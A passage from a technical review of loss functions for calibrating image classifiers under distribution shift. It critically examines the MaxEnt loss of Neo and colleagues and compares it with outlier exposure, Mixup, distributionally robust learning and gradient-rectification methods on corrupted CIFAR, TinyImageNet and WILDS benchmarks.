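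For an input that carries no information about its class, the true probabilities are the class frequencies. The best prediction under each loss is then:

| Loss | A | B | C | Mean class number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.70 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.457 | 0.318 | 0.225 | 1.77 |
| MaxEnt loss, mean form, γ = 1 | 0.664 | 0.238 | 0.097 | 1.43 |

Cross-entropy meets the mean constraint on its own, for the same reason that logistic regression does. Focal loss misses the target by 0.07 and the MaxEnt loss by 0.27. The added terms also turn an underconfident prediction into an overconfident one, since class A is the correct label only half the time. The constraint was supposed to keep predictions close to the class frequencies on this kind of input.

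### An uneven limit on confidence

The linear term does restrain confidence on clear examples, whereas focal loss alone sets no limit. For γ ≥ 1, focal loss is almost flat near a confidence of one, so even a weak linear push towards another class moves the best prediction to a lower value. The trouble is that the push depends on the class number:

| True class | Best prediction, focal loss with γ = 1 | Best prediction, mean form with γ = 1 |
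|---|---|---|
| A (number 1) | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| B (number 2) | B: 1 | B: 0.66, A: 0.34 |
| C (number 3) | C: 1 | C: 0.47, A: 0.53 |

For a perfectly clear example of class C, the loss is lowest when the network predicts class A. With only the global term, the push is half as strong, and the loss is lowest when the network correctly predicts C, with probability 0.66.

For class A, the lowest-numbered class, the linear term has the opposite of its intended effect. Its gradient keeps widening the logit gap, and as the gap grows, this gradient shrinks more slowly than focal loss's and at the same rate as cross-entropy's. The term therefore cancels the slower growth in confidence that made focal loss attractive.

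Neo and Chen found a similar reversal in reinforcement learning. A multiplier above 1 makes the program favor the actions it estimates to be worst, so they restrict the multiplier to values between 0 and 1. They also recalculate it throughout training, so the target keeps influencing the result. The published classifier algorithm does not restrict the multiplier to this range or recalculate it throughout training.

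Neo and colleagues report that the MaxEnt loss gives accuracies close to those of other losses, even on datasets with unequal classes. Either the multipliers in those experiments were much smaller than in this three-class example, or the code applied them differently.

### Equal class frequencies

If all classes are equally common, the uniform distribution already has the required mean, so g(0) = 0 and the multiplier is zero. The uniform distribution also has the required average of k² and the required variance, so their multipliers are zero too. The added terms vanish, and each of the three forms of the MaxEnt loss becomes plain focal loss with the same γ.

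This affects half of the published benchmarks, because CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet) have balanced training sets. According to the equations, any difference between focal loss and the MaxEnt loss on these datasets must come from a different γ, random variation between training runs or something in the code that the equations leave out.

For CIFAR-10, Neo and colleagues train on 45,000 images and keep 5,000 for validation. If they drew the 5,000 at random, the remaining classes would be slightly unequal in size, and the multiplier would typically be about ±0.0005. With γ = 1, the best confidence for a certain example of class 10 drops only from 1 to 0.996, but with γ = 2 it drops to 0.95. A random split could thus have some influence on confidence that is unrelated to the class frequencies of the task.

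Confusing the two ways of numbering the classes would produce a much larger multiplier, about 0.12 if a program numbered them from 1 to 10 but set the target to 4.5. With γ = 1, the loss would then favour class 1 for a clear image of class 10, and accuracy would collapse. The reported accuracies make this explanation unlikely.

One of the paper's comparisons also suggests that the code differs from the published equations. Neo and colleagues trained versions with and without the local terms on CIFAR-10 and found that the versions without them were underconfident on mildly corrupted images. Under the published equations, removing the local terms only halves a multiplier that is zero or close to it, and any effect on clear images would mostly be to raise confidence. The most natural explanation is that the local term in the code still depends on the label, for instance through a squared or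 absolute difference. If so, the tested loss may be better than the published formula.

### Renumbering the classes

The number assigned to a class is usually arbitrary. Many programs number classes alphabetically, so translating the class names into another language could change the numbers. That would change the mean constraint even though the images and their true labels stayed the same.

| Numbers of A, B and C | Mean | λ | A | B | C |
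|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.7 | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.310 | 0.195 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.9 | 0.151 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.285 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.8 | 0.305 | 0.438 | 0.238 | 0.323 |

The last three columns show the Gibbs distribution under each numbering. Swapping the numbers of A and B moves the mean from 1.7 to 1.9 and lowers the probability of A from 0.495 to 0.331. Class B then has the highest probability, although A is much more common. In the last row, C has a higher probability than B, although B is more common. The other three numberings reverse these and give the same probabilities, with the sign of λ changed.

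In the variance form, the Gibbs distribution depends even on whether the class numbering starts at 0 or 1. The Gibbs probability of A is 0.478 if the classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, but 0.453 if they are numbered 0, 1 and 2. In the combined form, the Gibbs distribution equals the class frequencies under any numbering when there are three classes, but this is not guaranteed with four or more. Even with three classes, the training penalty depends on which class has which number.

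These problems would not arise if the class numbers measured a quantity. A mean is meaningful for grades of disease severity, where grade 3 is further from grade 1 than grade 2 is. It is also meaningful in Neo and Chen's reinforcement-learning work, because they average the actions' estimated future rewards. "Cat", "dog" and "horse" have no such order, but one could constrain the frequency of each class separately. The maximum-entropy distribution would then be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) however the classes were numbered. This would correct the target, but a fixed linear penalty would still have the faults described above.

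### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints assume the test data has the same class frequencies as the training data. They say the true frequencies are hard to know once a model is in use, so further approximations may be necessary. They also expect their method, like many others, to do poorly when the test distribution is very different from the training distribution.

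Artificially corrupted test sets satisfy this assumption if the original test set has the same class frequencies as the training set, because blurring a photograph doesn't change its label. Data from new camera traps or hospitals often violates it. In the pneumonia example, a constraint based on the frequency before the outbreak would keep predictions near the wrong value.

The other limitation is that the global and local versions of a constraint share one multiplier. Neo and colleagues suggest that separate multipliers could balance the two, but note that these would need careful tuning on a separate validation set. With the current equations, separate multipliers would not balance them. For the mean form, the constraints would contribute only (λ_G + λ_L) Σₖ k pₖ to the gradient, so every pair of multipliers with the same sum would train the same network. Balancing the constraints would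 require loss terms in which the targets affect the gradient, such as squared differences.

Users may still need to tune the MaxEnt loss, even though its multipliers are set automatically. In the study of facial expressions, Neo and Chen describe the multiplier as controlling the strength of the constraint, as one would describe a setting that users adjust. They also add a second penalty that limits how far the largest logit may exceed the others. Users must choose both γ and this margin carefully on validation data. Neo and Chen warn that the validation data may not resemble the test data, and that settings chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

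## Training on outliers, mixed images or unlabelled target data

The MaxEnt loss uses only the training images and their labels. Other losses act directly on a network's predictions outside the training data, so they need extra inputs: images of unrelated things, blends of training images, altered copies of training images, or unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used.

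### Outliers and the uniform target

Here an outlier is an unrelated input, such as a photograph of a brick wall, that developers deliberately add to the training set. In 2018, Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed the entropic open-set loss, which uses cross-entropy for ordinary examples and a different term for outliers:

outlier term = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

This is the cross-entropy against a label that gives every class a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine has a loss of (0.09 + 9 × 4.61)/10 = 4.15. The uniform prediction has a loss of log 10 = 2.30, the lowest possible value.

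The gradient with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K. The confident prediction gives a gradient of 0.81 for the top class, and the gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes uniform. The target therefore affects training, unlike the constants in the published MaxEnt loss.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich also introduced in 2018, adds the same term with a weight λ and draws the outliers from a large, varied collection. The aim is for a network trained to be unsure about many unrelated images to also be unsure about kinds it has not seen in training. (Developers can also leave the training loss unchanged and use outliers only to fit a temperature.) Both methods are meant for detecting unrelated inputs. Detection depends only on how confidences are ranked, so good detection is not evidence of calibration on shifted inputs.

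### Blends of two classes

*Mix-MaxEnt* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2021) needs no outside data. It creates artificial inputs by taking a weighted average of two training images from different classes, such as a cat and a dog. Training minimises cross-entropy on the ordinary images and rewards high entropy on the blends. The blends lie between the clusters that the classes form inside the network, and the reward is meant to surround each cluster with a region of high uncertainty.

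The entropy reward and the outlier term are both optimized by the uniform prediction, but their gradients differ in size. For the prediction of 0.91, the gradient lowering the top logit has size 0.37 for the entropy reward and 0.81 for the outlier term. If the top class has a probability of 0.9991 and the others 0.0001 each, the sizes are 0.008 and 0.90. The entropy reward therefore has little effect when the network is very overconfident, so it works best if applied before the network becomes certain about the blends.

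Pinto and colleagues report higher accuracy, better calibration on familiar data and reliable uncertainty estimates on shifted and unrelated inputs. But a uniform target is a strange choice for an even blend of a cat and a dog, which looks much more like either animal than like a truck. Mixup, an older technique, labels such a blend half "cat" and half "dog", so with ten classes the best confidence is 0.5, instead of 0.1 with a uniform target.

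Mixup lowers calibration error on shifted images without explicitly pushing predictions towards the uniform distribution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a DenseNet-121 in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, ECE fell from 23.5% with ordinary training to 14.8% with Mixup on CIFAR-10-C, and from 41.2% to 12.4% on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. Applying a temperature fitted on clean images then raised the CIFAR-10-C figure to 17.8%. This suggests that Mixup had left the network underconfident on clean images, and that part of the gain came from this underconfidence.

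### When uniform confidence is too low

The main objection to a uniform target is that it suits unrelated inputs but not shifted ones. Suppose a ten-class network classifies foggy photographs with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.95, so it is overconfident by 0.25. If training on outliers pushed these predictions all the way to uniform, confidence would fall to 0.10 and the network would be underconfident by 0.60. With the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, the Brier score would also worsen from 0.57 to 0.90, whereas a confidence of 0.70 would give a score of 0.50.

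Defenders of these methods can reply that the uniform target applies only to the outliers. If the network can tell a foggy cat from an outlier, it can stay confident about the cat. How far this holds depends on how much the two kinds of input overlap. Take a region of inputs where 70% of the ordinary training images show cats and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. With λ = 0.5, a network flexible enough to minimise the loss there gives these probabilities for "cat":

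| Outliers per ordinary image in the region | Best probability for "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 |

However, where outliers and shifted inputs don't overlap, the outlier term doesn't change confidence on shifted inputs, so any overconfidence remains. Where they do overlap, confidence falls, but by an amount that depends on the choice of outliers and not on the network's accuracy. The right amount of overlap could lower confidence from 0.95 to exactly 0.70, but the loss isn't designed to produce that result. Settling the matter would require comparing confidence with accuracy on shifted images before and after training on outliers, which detection scores can't do.

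### Entropy maximisation on the new inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the distribution where the classifier will be used, often called target data, show which inputs to expect. Wang and colleagues use them to multiply each input's logits by p_old(x)/p_new(x). *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) derived this rule from a worst-case problem. The approach is called distributionally robust learning.

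The aim is to choose predictions f with a low cross-entropy on the new inputs. An imaginary opponent chooses the true label probabilities q so as to make that cross-entropy as high as possible:

min over f, max over q: E_new[−Σₖ qₖ(x) log fₖ(x)]

The opponent's choice must agree with the labelled training data. Write φ(x) for the features of an input and cₖ for the training average of φ(x) multiplied by one for examples of class k and by zero for all others. Then q must satisfy

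E_old[qₖ(x) φ(x)] = cₖ, for every class k.

This is the constraint behind logistic regression. Under covariate shift, a restriction measured on the old data also applies to the new data.

The loss is convex in f and linear in q, so we can swap the minimum and maximum. For a fixed q, the best prediction is f = q because cross-entropy is strictly proper, and the loss is then the entropy of q. This leaves a maximum-entropy problem, in which we choose the f with the largest average entropy on the new inputs, subject to the constraints from the old ones.

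Let θₖ be the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints and ν(x) the multiplier that makes the probabilities for input x sum to one. The derivative with respect to fₖ(x) is zero when

p_new(x)(log fₖ(x) + 1) = p_old(x) θₖ · φ(x) + ν(x).

Dividing by p_new(x) gives

fₖ(x) ∝ exp([p_old(x)/p_new(x)] θₖ · φ(x)).

The ratio appears because the entropy weights inputs by how common they are in the new data, while the constraints weight them by how common they are in the old data. The solution therefore gives confident predictions mainly where old inputs are common and new ones are rare. With two classes and a logit gap of 3, confidence is 0.998 at a ratio of 2, 0.95 at a ratio of 1, 0.68 at a ratio of 1/4, and 0.5 where the old data have no inputs. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the result is ordinary logistic regression.

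Training needs no labels for the new inputs, because the gradient for θₖ is cₖ − E_old[fₖ(x) φ(x)]. Unlike training with the MaxEnt loss, it keeps adjusting the multipliers until the constraints hold for the network's actual predictions.

A more common approach to covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by p_new(x)/p_old(x). Liu and Ziebart point out that a few examples with huge weights can dominate the result and make the predictions too confident. They also prove that importance weighting is a special case of their method, obtained by adding the assumption that the reweighted training averages hold exactly on the new data.

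Real labels are usually less adverse than the worst case, so we should expect underconfidence. Wang and colleagues find that their version tends to be underconfident, a fault critics also expect from a uniform target.

### The density ratio in practice

The ratio is hard to estimate for images. Wang and colleagues train a second network alongside the classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an image a 20% chance of being old and an 80% chance of being new, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The classification loss also influences the ratios, most of which end up between 0.1 and 10. If the two sets of images hardly overlap, the true ratio for a new image would be close to zero and the prediction nearly uniform, so the more moderate learned ratios keep the method usable. But the learned ratios need not match the true ones, as the paper acknowledges, and the worst-case guarantee no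 longer strictly applies.

One of the main tests is VisDA, in which a network learns 12 classes from computer-generated images and then classifies photographs. ECE fell from 9.6% with the ordinary network to 2.2% with the robust one, while accuracy rose from 55.0% to 62.8%. The difference between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so average confidence was at most 64.6% for the ordinary network and at least 60.7% for the robust one. Confidence therefore fell by no more than 4 points, and higher accuracy seems to explain much of the better calibration.

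The comparison with temperature scaling on VisDA is unreliable. The paper reports an ECE of 2.1% for temperature scaling fitted with labels from the new data, but it lists the accuracy as 77.1%, against 55.0% for the ordinary network. Temperature scaling can't change the predicted class, so the 77.1% must be a mistake or come from another network.

Wang and colleagues also trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, sorting the photographs into five groups by how often people had matched them to their class. In the group that people matched least often, ECE fell from 0.269 to 0.013. In the three groups that people matched most often, the method's ECE was between 0.001 and 0.002. These three values are suspiciously low, because with 2,000 images, an accuracy of 60% and a single bin, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically have an ECE of about 0.009 by chance.

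### Matching accuracy at each confidence level

The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues also uses unlabelled target data but doesn't need a density ratio. It builds on their theorem that accuracy at a given confidence survives a covariate shift if the average chance of being right at that confidence stays the same. The loss measures how far this average moves:

loss = Σⱼ wⱼ |Aⱼ_old − Aⱼ_new|

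Here Aⱼ is the average estimated chance of a correct prediction among the inputs in confidence bin j, and wⱼ is the share of the new inputs in that bin. For the earlier mix of easy and hard photographs, the averages are 0.90 and 0.775, so the loss is 0.125. The loss falls to zero if the network gives easy and hard photographs confidences in different bins.

A loss of zero means only that the classifier is as well calibrated on the new data as on the old. Dong and colleagues therefore also train with cross-entropy. They estimate the probability of a correct prediction with an extra output layer, which they train on the old labels and calibrate on the old data. To make the loss differentiable, they let each input belong partly to several bins. They also keep running averages for each bin, because a small batch of images gives a biased gradient.

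The weak point is the extra output layer, which has learned only from old labels and so can be overconfident on new inputs for the same reasons as the classifier. Training could also lower the loss by making the layer's estimates for old and new inputs more alike, whether or not those estimates are correct. The covariate shift assumption doesn't rule this out for kinds of image missing from the old data.

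The experiments used three collections of digits, the PACS dataset (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes) and sketches of ImageNet classes. In each test, one collection or style served as the unlabelled new data and the others as training data. The comparison included distributionally robust learning in its published form, *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2023), and PseudoCal, which blends images to create a stand-in for labelled target data. The last column gives the result when the network could use labels from the new data. All figures are ECE in percent, averaged over ten runs:

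| New data and network | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Distributionally robust learning | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| House numbers, DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 42.0 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
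| PACS photographs, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 27.1 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Temperature scaling barely helped. Soft-ECE, a smooth version of ECE used as a training loss on the old data, also barely helped (62.2% on house numbers with LeNet-5). The methods that use the new inputs did much better. The expectation consistency loss had the lowest error in nearly every test, but often by less than a percentage point, and PseudoCal was slightly better in one of the digit tests. Accuracy changed by about two points at most in either direction, so the improvement came from the confidences.

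If the DenseNet40 was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 80.8% means that it classified fewer than a fifth of the house numbers correctly. The loss still left an error of 38.4%. Both this method and distributionally robust learning also require the developer to know the new distribution in advance, collect inputs from it and train again when it changes.

### Filtering the training images

Zhang and colleagues propose frequency-aware gradient rectification for cases where no target data exist. They attribute overconfidence under shift to shortcuts, which are fine textures that happen to predict the class in the training set. The network learns these textures and stays confident when noise or a new camera changes them. To counter this, they remove fine detail from some training images so that the network has to rely more on overall shape.

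In each epoch the method filters 5% of the images, discarding fine detail the way JPEG compression does. It cuts each of these images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for finer patterns, so most of the fine ones vanish.

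Filtering alone makes the network underconfident on clean images. The method therefore computes two gradients at each step. One comes from the main loss on filtered and unfiltered images together, and the other from Soft-ECE on unfiltered images only. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the main gradient:

g = g_main − [(g_main · g_cal) / ‖g_cal‖²] g_cal

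For example, if g_main is (3, 1) and g_cal is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (2, 2), which is perpendicular to g_cal. A small enough step along it changes the calibration loss only by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. This method doesn't require choosing a weight for the calibration loss.

This protection applies to calibration on training images. Late in training, a network classifies nearly all of those correctly, so good calibration on them means a confidence close to one. The correction should therefore hold confidence up, while the filtering pulls it down. The results for a ResNet-50 fit this account. The main loss is dual focal loss, a version of focal loss that also takes the most likely wrong class into account. The figures are ECE in percent:

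| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.2 | 22.6 | 17.1 | 38.3 |
| Dual focal loss | 1.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| With filtering only | 11.5 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| With gradient correction only | 2.2 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| With both | 0.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 10.5 |

On its own, the gradient correction gave worse calibration on corrupted images than plain dual focal loss. On CIFAR-10, the full method gave better calibration than dual focal loss on both clean and corrupted images, so it did more than lower confidence everywhere. On CIFAR-100, it improved calibration by less than two points on corrupted images and worsened it by more than one point on clean ones.

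The shortcut explanation has weaker support than the method. A network that had stopped relying on fragile textures should classify more corrupted images correctly, but accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 was only 75.2%, compared with 74.6% for cross-entropy, and the two were practically equal on corrupted CIFAR-100. The filter can't prepare a network for every kind of shift. Fog and changes in brightness, for example, mostly affect the coarse patterns that it keeps.

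Corrupted CIFAR also favours the method slightly, because JPEG compression is one of the 15 test corruptions. That alone can't account for a drop from 22.6% to 6.8%, but the result depends on training details. In a separate test, ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 ranged from 7.8% with batches of 32 images to 14.8% with batches of 512. With batches of 128, the size used in the main experiments, it was 12.2%.

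Tests on natural shifts avoid the problem with JPEG. On WILDS tumour images from a new hospital, ECE was 12.2% with cross-entropy and 2.7% with dual focal loss. For the full method, the paper gives 2.4% in one place and 1.1% in another. Filtering without the gradient correction reached 2.2%, so the correction helped here only if the 1.1% figure is right. On photographs from new camera traps, the full method and filtering alone both had an ECE of 2.6%, compared with 15.0% for cross-entropy.

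The gains were smaller when the style of the images changed. Office-Home contains everyday objects shown as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. They call this a semantic shift, although every test object belongs to a class seen in training. Average ECE was 36.5% with cross-entropy, 22.9% with dual focal loss and 20.4% with the full method.

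## The authors' experiments with the MaxEnt loss

The MaxEnt loss uses neither outliers nor target data, so it is most naturally compared with other losses that need only the labelled training set. Neo and colleagues compared it with six such losses on shifted test sets. The published equations may not match the code, so the results are evidence about the loss as implemented rather than as published.

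### Six benchmarks and seven losses

Three of the benchmarks are the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with 19 types of corruption at five severities. The other three come from WILDS and involve detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17), identifying animals in photographs from new camera traps (iWildCam), and classifying buildings and land use in satellite images (FMoW). Neo and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets, a ResNet-50 for TinyImageNet, and ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks for WILDS. These are all fairly small convolutional networks, and the comparison includes no Vision Transformers.

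Besides cross-entropy and focal loss, the authors compared MaxEnt loss with four other losses. Inverse focal loss reverses focal loss by giving extra weight to examples that the network already classifies well. AvUC (accuracy versus uncertainty) favors high certainty for correct predictions and low certainty for wrong ones, and Soft AvUC is a smoother version of it. PolyLoss adds an adjustable polynomial term to cross-entropy.

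Neo and colleagues trained each network three times from different random seeds, with ordinary labels and no temperature scaling. The table gives the average ECE in percent, computed with 15 bins, and the accuracy in brackets:

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Best of the other four | MaxEnt, mean form | MaxEnt, variance form | MaxEnt, combined form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.5 (77.9) | 9.3 (77.8) | Soft AvUC, 10.7 (72.3) | 8.7 (77.1) | 8.9 (76.8) | 11.5 (76.6) |
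| CIFAR-100-C | 10.2 (52.5) | 8.8 (52.8) | PolyLoss, 11.4 (52.6) | 6.3 (52.7) | 8.6 (51.7) | 7.3 (52.2) |
| TinyImageNet-C | 15.7 (25.2) | 13.9 (24.4) | Soft AvUC, 10.8 (21.8) | 10.2 (22.0) | 9.4 (21.2) | 10.5 (22.6) |
| Camelyon17 | 15.5 (81.7) | 12.4 (83.3) | Inverse focal, 14.2 (84.3) | 12.3 (82.7) | 11.9 (83.0) | 8.3 (83.4) |
| iWildCam | 30.6 (52.2) | 20.8 (53.4) | Soft AvUC, 18.7 (51.1) | 20.0 (53.9) | 25.0 (50.6) | 19.4 (51.8) |
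| FMoW | 39.8 (64.9) | 33.1 (64.9) | AvUC, 5.8 (65.1) | 5.6 (65.6) | 4.6 (66.5) | 8.5 (66.1) |

All three forms of the MaxEnt loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on every test set. Focal loss is the more informative comparison, since the MaxEnt loss adds terms to focal loss. The mean form had a lower ECE than focal loss on every test set, but by only 0.1 points on Camelyon17 and 0.8 on iWildCam. The variance form had a clearly higher ECE than focal loss on iWildCam, and the combined form had a higher ECE on CIFAR-10-C. Soft AvUC had the lowest ECE on iWildCam.

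Each of the three forms of the MaxEnt loss beat the other two on two test sets. Choosing the best form after seeing the test results gives the MaxEnt loss three attempts and each rival only one. Neo and colleagues say only that different constraints can lead to different results after optimisation. They give no rule for choosing a form beforehand, but the mean form looks like the safest choice.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. On Camelyon17, the combined form's ECE was 8.3 with a standard error of 2.0, against 12.4 with a standard error of 1.7 for focal loss. The gap of 4.1 is about one and a half times its standard error. The mean form's advantage on CIFAR-100-C is less likely to be due to chance, with a gap of 2.5 and a standard error of about 0.7.

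On iWildCam, the combined form had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov error of 12.2, far below its ECE of 19.4, so its confidence was too high at some levels and too low at others. For the mean form, both errors were 20.0.

### Lower accuracy on TinyImageNet

Accuracy on TinyImageNet-C fell from 25.2% with cross-entropy to between 21.2% and 22.6% with the MaxEnt loss, although Neo and colleagues report no significant drops in accuracy. The standard errors were only 0.1. The variance form gave about one-sixth fewer correct answers than cross-entropy.

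If these networks were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 41% for cross-entropy and 31% for the variance form. ECE improved clearly because confidence dropped by ten points while accuracy dropped by four. A Brier score would show whether the better calibration made up for the lost accuracy, but the main results include only ECE, classwise ECE and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error.

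The drop is also hard to reconcile with the published equations, which make all three forms equal to focal loss on this balanced dataset. Focal loss reached 24.4%, and a gap of two to three points is too large to be chance. The tests must therefore have used a different γ or code that includes steps missing from the equations.

### The satellite figures

The gain over focal loss is by far the largest on FMoW, where the variance form reduces calibration error from 33.1 to 4.6. But the cross-entropy figures for this dataset seem inconsistent. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is right 64.9% of the time can be overconfident by at most 35.1 points on average. Yet the reported ECE and Kolmogorov–Smirnov error are both 39.8. Errors that large would require an average confidence near 25%, and such severe underconfidence is very unlikely after training with cross-entropy.

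Zhang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet-121 on FMoW with cross-entropy. They report an accuracy of 52.3% and an ECE of 41.9%, which is possible for an overconfident network with an average confidence of about 94%. Perhaps Neo and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on different parts of the dataset. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the FMoW result deserves little weight. Averaged over the other five test sets, ECE was 13.0 for focal loss and 11.5 for the mean form, a much smaller improvement.

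### Adding temperature scaling or label smoothing

Neo and colleagues then combined the MaxEnt loss with the two standard corrections. For temperature scaling, they tried the values 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set. For label smoothing, they moved 1% of each label's probability. These are the ECE figures for the mean form, in percent:

| Test set | Mean form alone | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
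|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 8.7 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 6.3 | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 10.2 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| iWildCam | 20.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| FMoW | 5.6 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

Every temperature on the search list is above 1, so scaling could only lower the network's confidence. On CIFAR-100-C, scaling evidently lowered confidence too far. If the list had included 1, the search could have left confidence unchanged.

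Temperature scaling helped most on the WILDS datasets, where it had the unusual advantage of being fitted on labelled examples with a shift similar to that of the test images. The validation images in these datasets are themselves shifted, coming for example from a hospital that is not in the training set.

The paper gives these results only for the MaxEnt loss, so it is unclear whether the loss would keep its advantage if temperature scaling were also applied to the competing methods. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the advantage could be small. In their tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of cross-entropy from 12.2% to 6.2% on Camelyon17, from 15.0% to 3.6% on iWildCam and from 41.9% to 5.7% on FMoW, where the result is almost the same as the mean form's 5.6%. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently. On iWildCam, for instance,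 Zhang and colleagues reached an accuracy of 77.5% with cross-entropy, against 52.2% for Neo and colleagues.

Label smoothing changed the labels only slightly but had surprisingly large effects, probably in part because focal loss is so flat near a confidence of one. With 100 classes and 1% smoothing, the confidence that minimizes the loss on a perfectly clear example is 0.99 under cross-entropy, 0.93 under focal loss with γ = 1 and 0.78 with γ = 3. On CIFAR-100-C, where the mean form's ECE was already low, smoothing seems to have made the network underconfident.

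The comparison omits ensembles, which performed best on corrupted images in the 2019 benchmark and which Roschewitz and colleagues still found among the most effective methods under shift in 2025. An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and run, so a single network with a better loss could be worth using even if the ensemble is better calibrated. Readers need calibration results for both to judge whether it is.

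### What produces the improvement

Neo and colleagues tested the MaxEnt loss on CIFAR-10 with and without its local terms. With only the global terms, the three forms of the loss were calibrated almost identically at every severity. Adding the local terms improved calibration on mildly corrupted images, and the mean form was then the best calibrated. Neo and colleagues credit the constraints taken from the training set, but these results suggest a different explanation.

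The published equations predict the close match between the global versions when classes are balanced. The differences between the forms must then come from the local terms. If these terms depend on the label in the code, a new way of tying predictions to individual labels is what helps on CIFAR-10, and the class frequencies contribute almost nothing.

In a second analysis, Neo and colleagues examined the features that a ResNet-18 passes to its last layer. For each loss and each level of corruption in the CIFAR images, they plotted ECE against the average length of the feature vector. Shorter vectors generally went with lower ECE, and the MaxEnt loss produced short vectors and low ECE. They take this as a sign that the constraints protect against overfitting and distribution shift.

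A simpler explanation is that shorter feature vectors make a network less confident. The last layer multiplies the features by its weights, so halving every feature halves the logits, apart from the biases, much as a temperature of 2 would. In a set of mostly overconfident networks, the less confident ones will have lower ECE, whatever makes them less confident. The reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100-C fit this explanation. Networks trained with most of the other losses were overconfident and put most of their predictions in the highest confidence bins, while those trained with the MaxEnt loss spread their predictions more evenly. AvUC and Soft AvUC did not follow the pattern for feature length, so length alone does not determine calibration.

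### A test by another group

Zhang and colleagues included the mean form among the rivals of their own method, frequency-aware gradient rectification. They ran the code that Neo and colleagues had released, with γ = 1, and averaged three runs over 15 types of corruption. Unlike the original paper, they also applied temperature scaling to every rival, searching from 0.1 to 5. FLSD-53 is the version of focal loss that switches between γ = 5 and γ = 3. All figures are ECE in percent:

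| Network and test set | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | FLSD-53 | MaxEnt, mean form | MaxEnt, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10-C | 22.6 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100-C | 38.3 | 14.1 | 20.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet-C | 35.5 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 27.2 | 17.5 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
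| DenseNet-121, TinyImageNet-C | 25.8 | 36.2 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 17.1 |

The test supports the original claim on the two CIFAR sets, where the MaxEnt loss had a much lower ECE than cross-entropy and also beat FLSD-53 with both networks. FLSD-53 uses higher values of γ, so it should lower confidence more than focal loss with γ = 1 does. The MaxEnt loss's advantage on these balanced datasets is therefore another sign that the released code contains something that is not in the published equations.

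The ranking reversed on TinyImageNet-C, where the MaxEnt loss gave better calibration than plain cross-entropy but clearly worse calibration than FLSD-53. Accuracy again fell, from 24.3% with cross-entropy to 19.6% for the ResNet-50 and 21.1% for the DenseNet-121. Neo and colleagues had found the same drop in accuracy, but they also found a large improvement in calibration over focal loss, which Zhang and colleagues did not reproduce.

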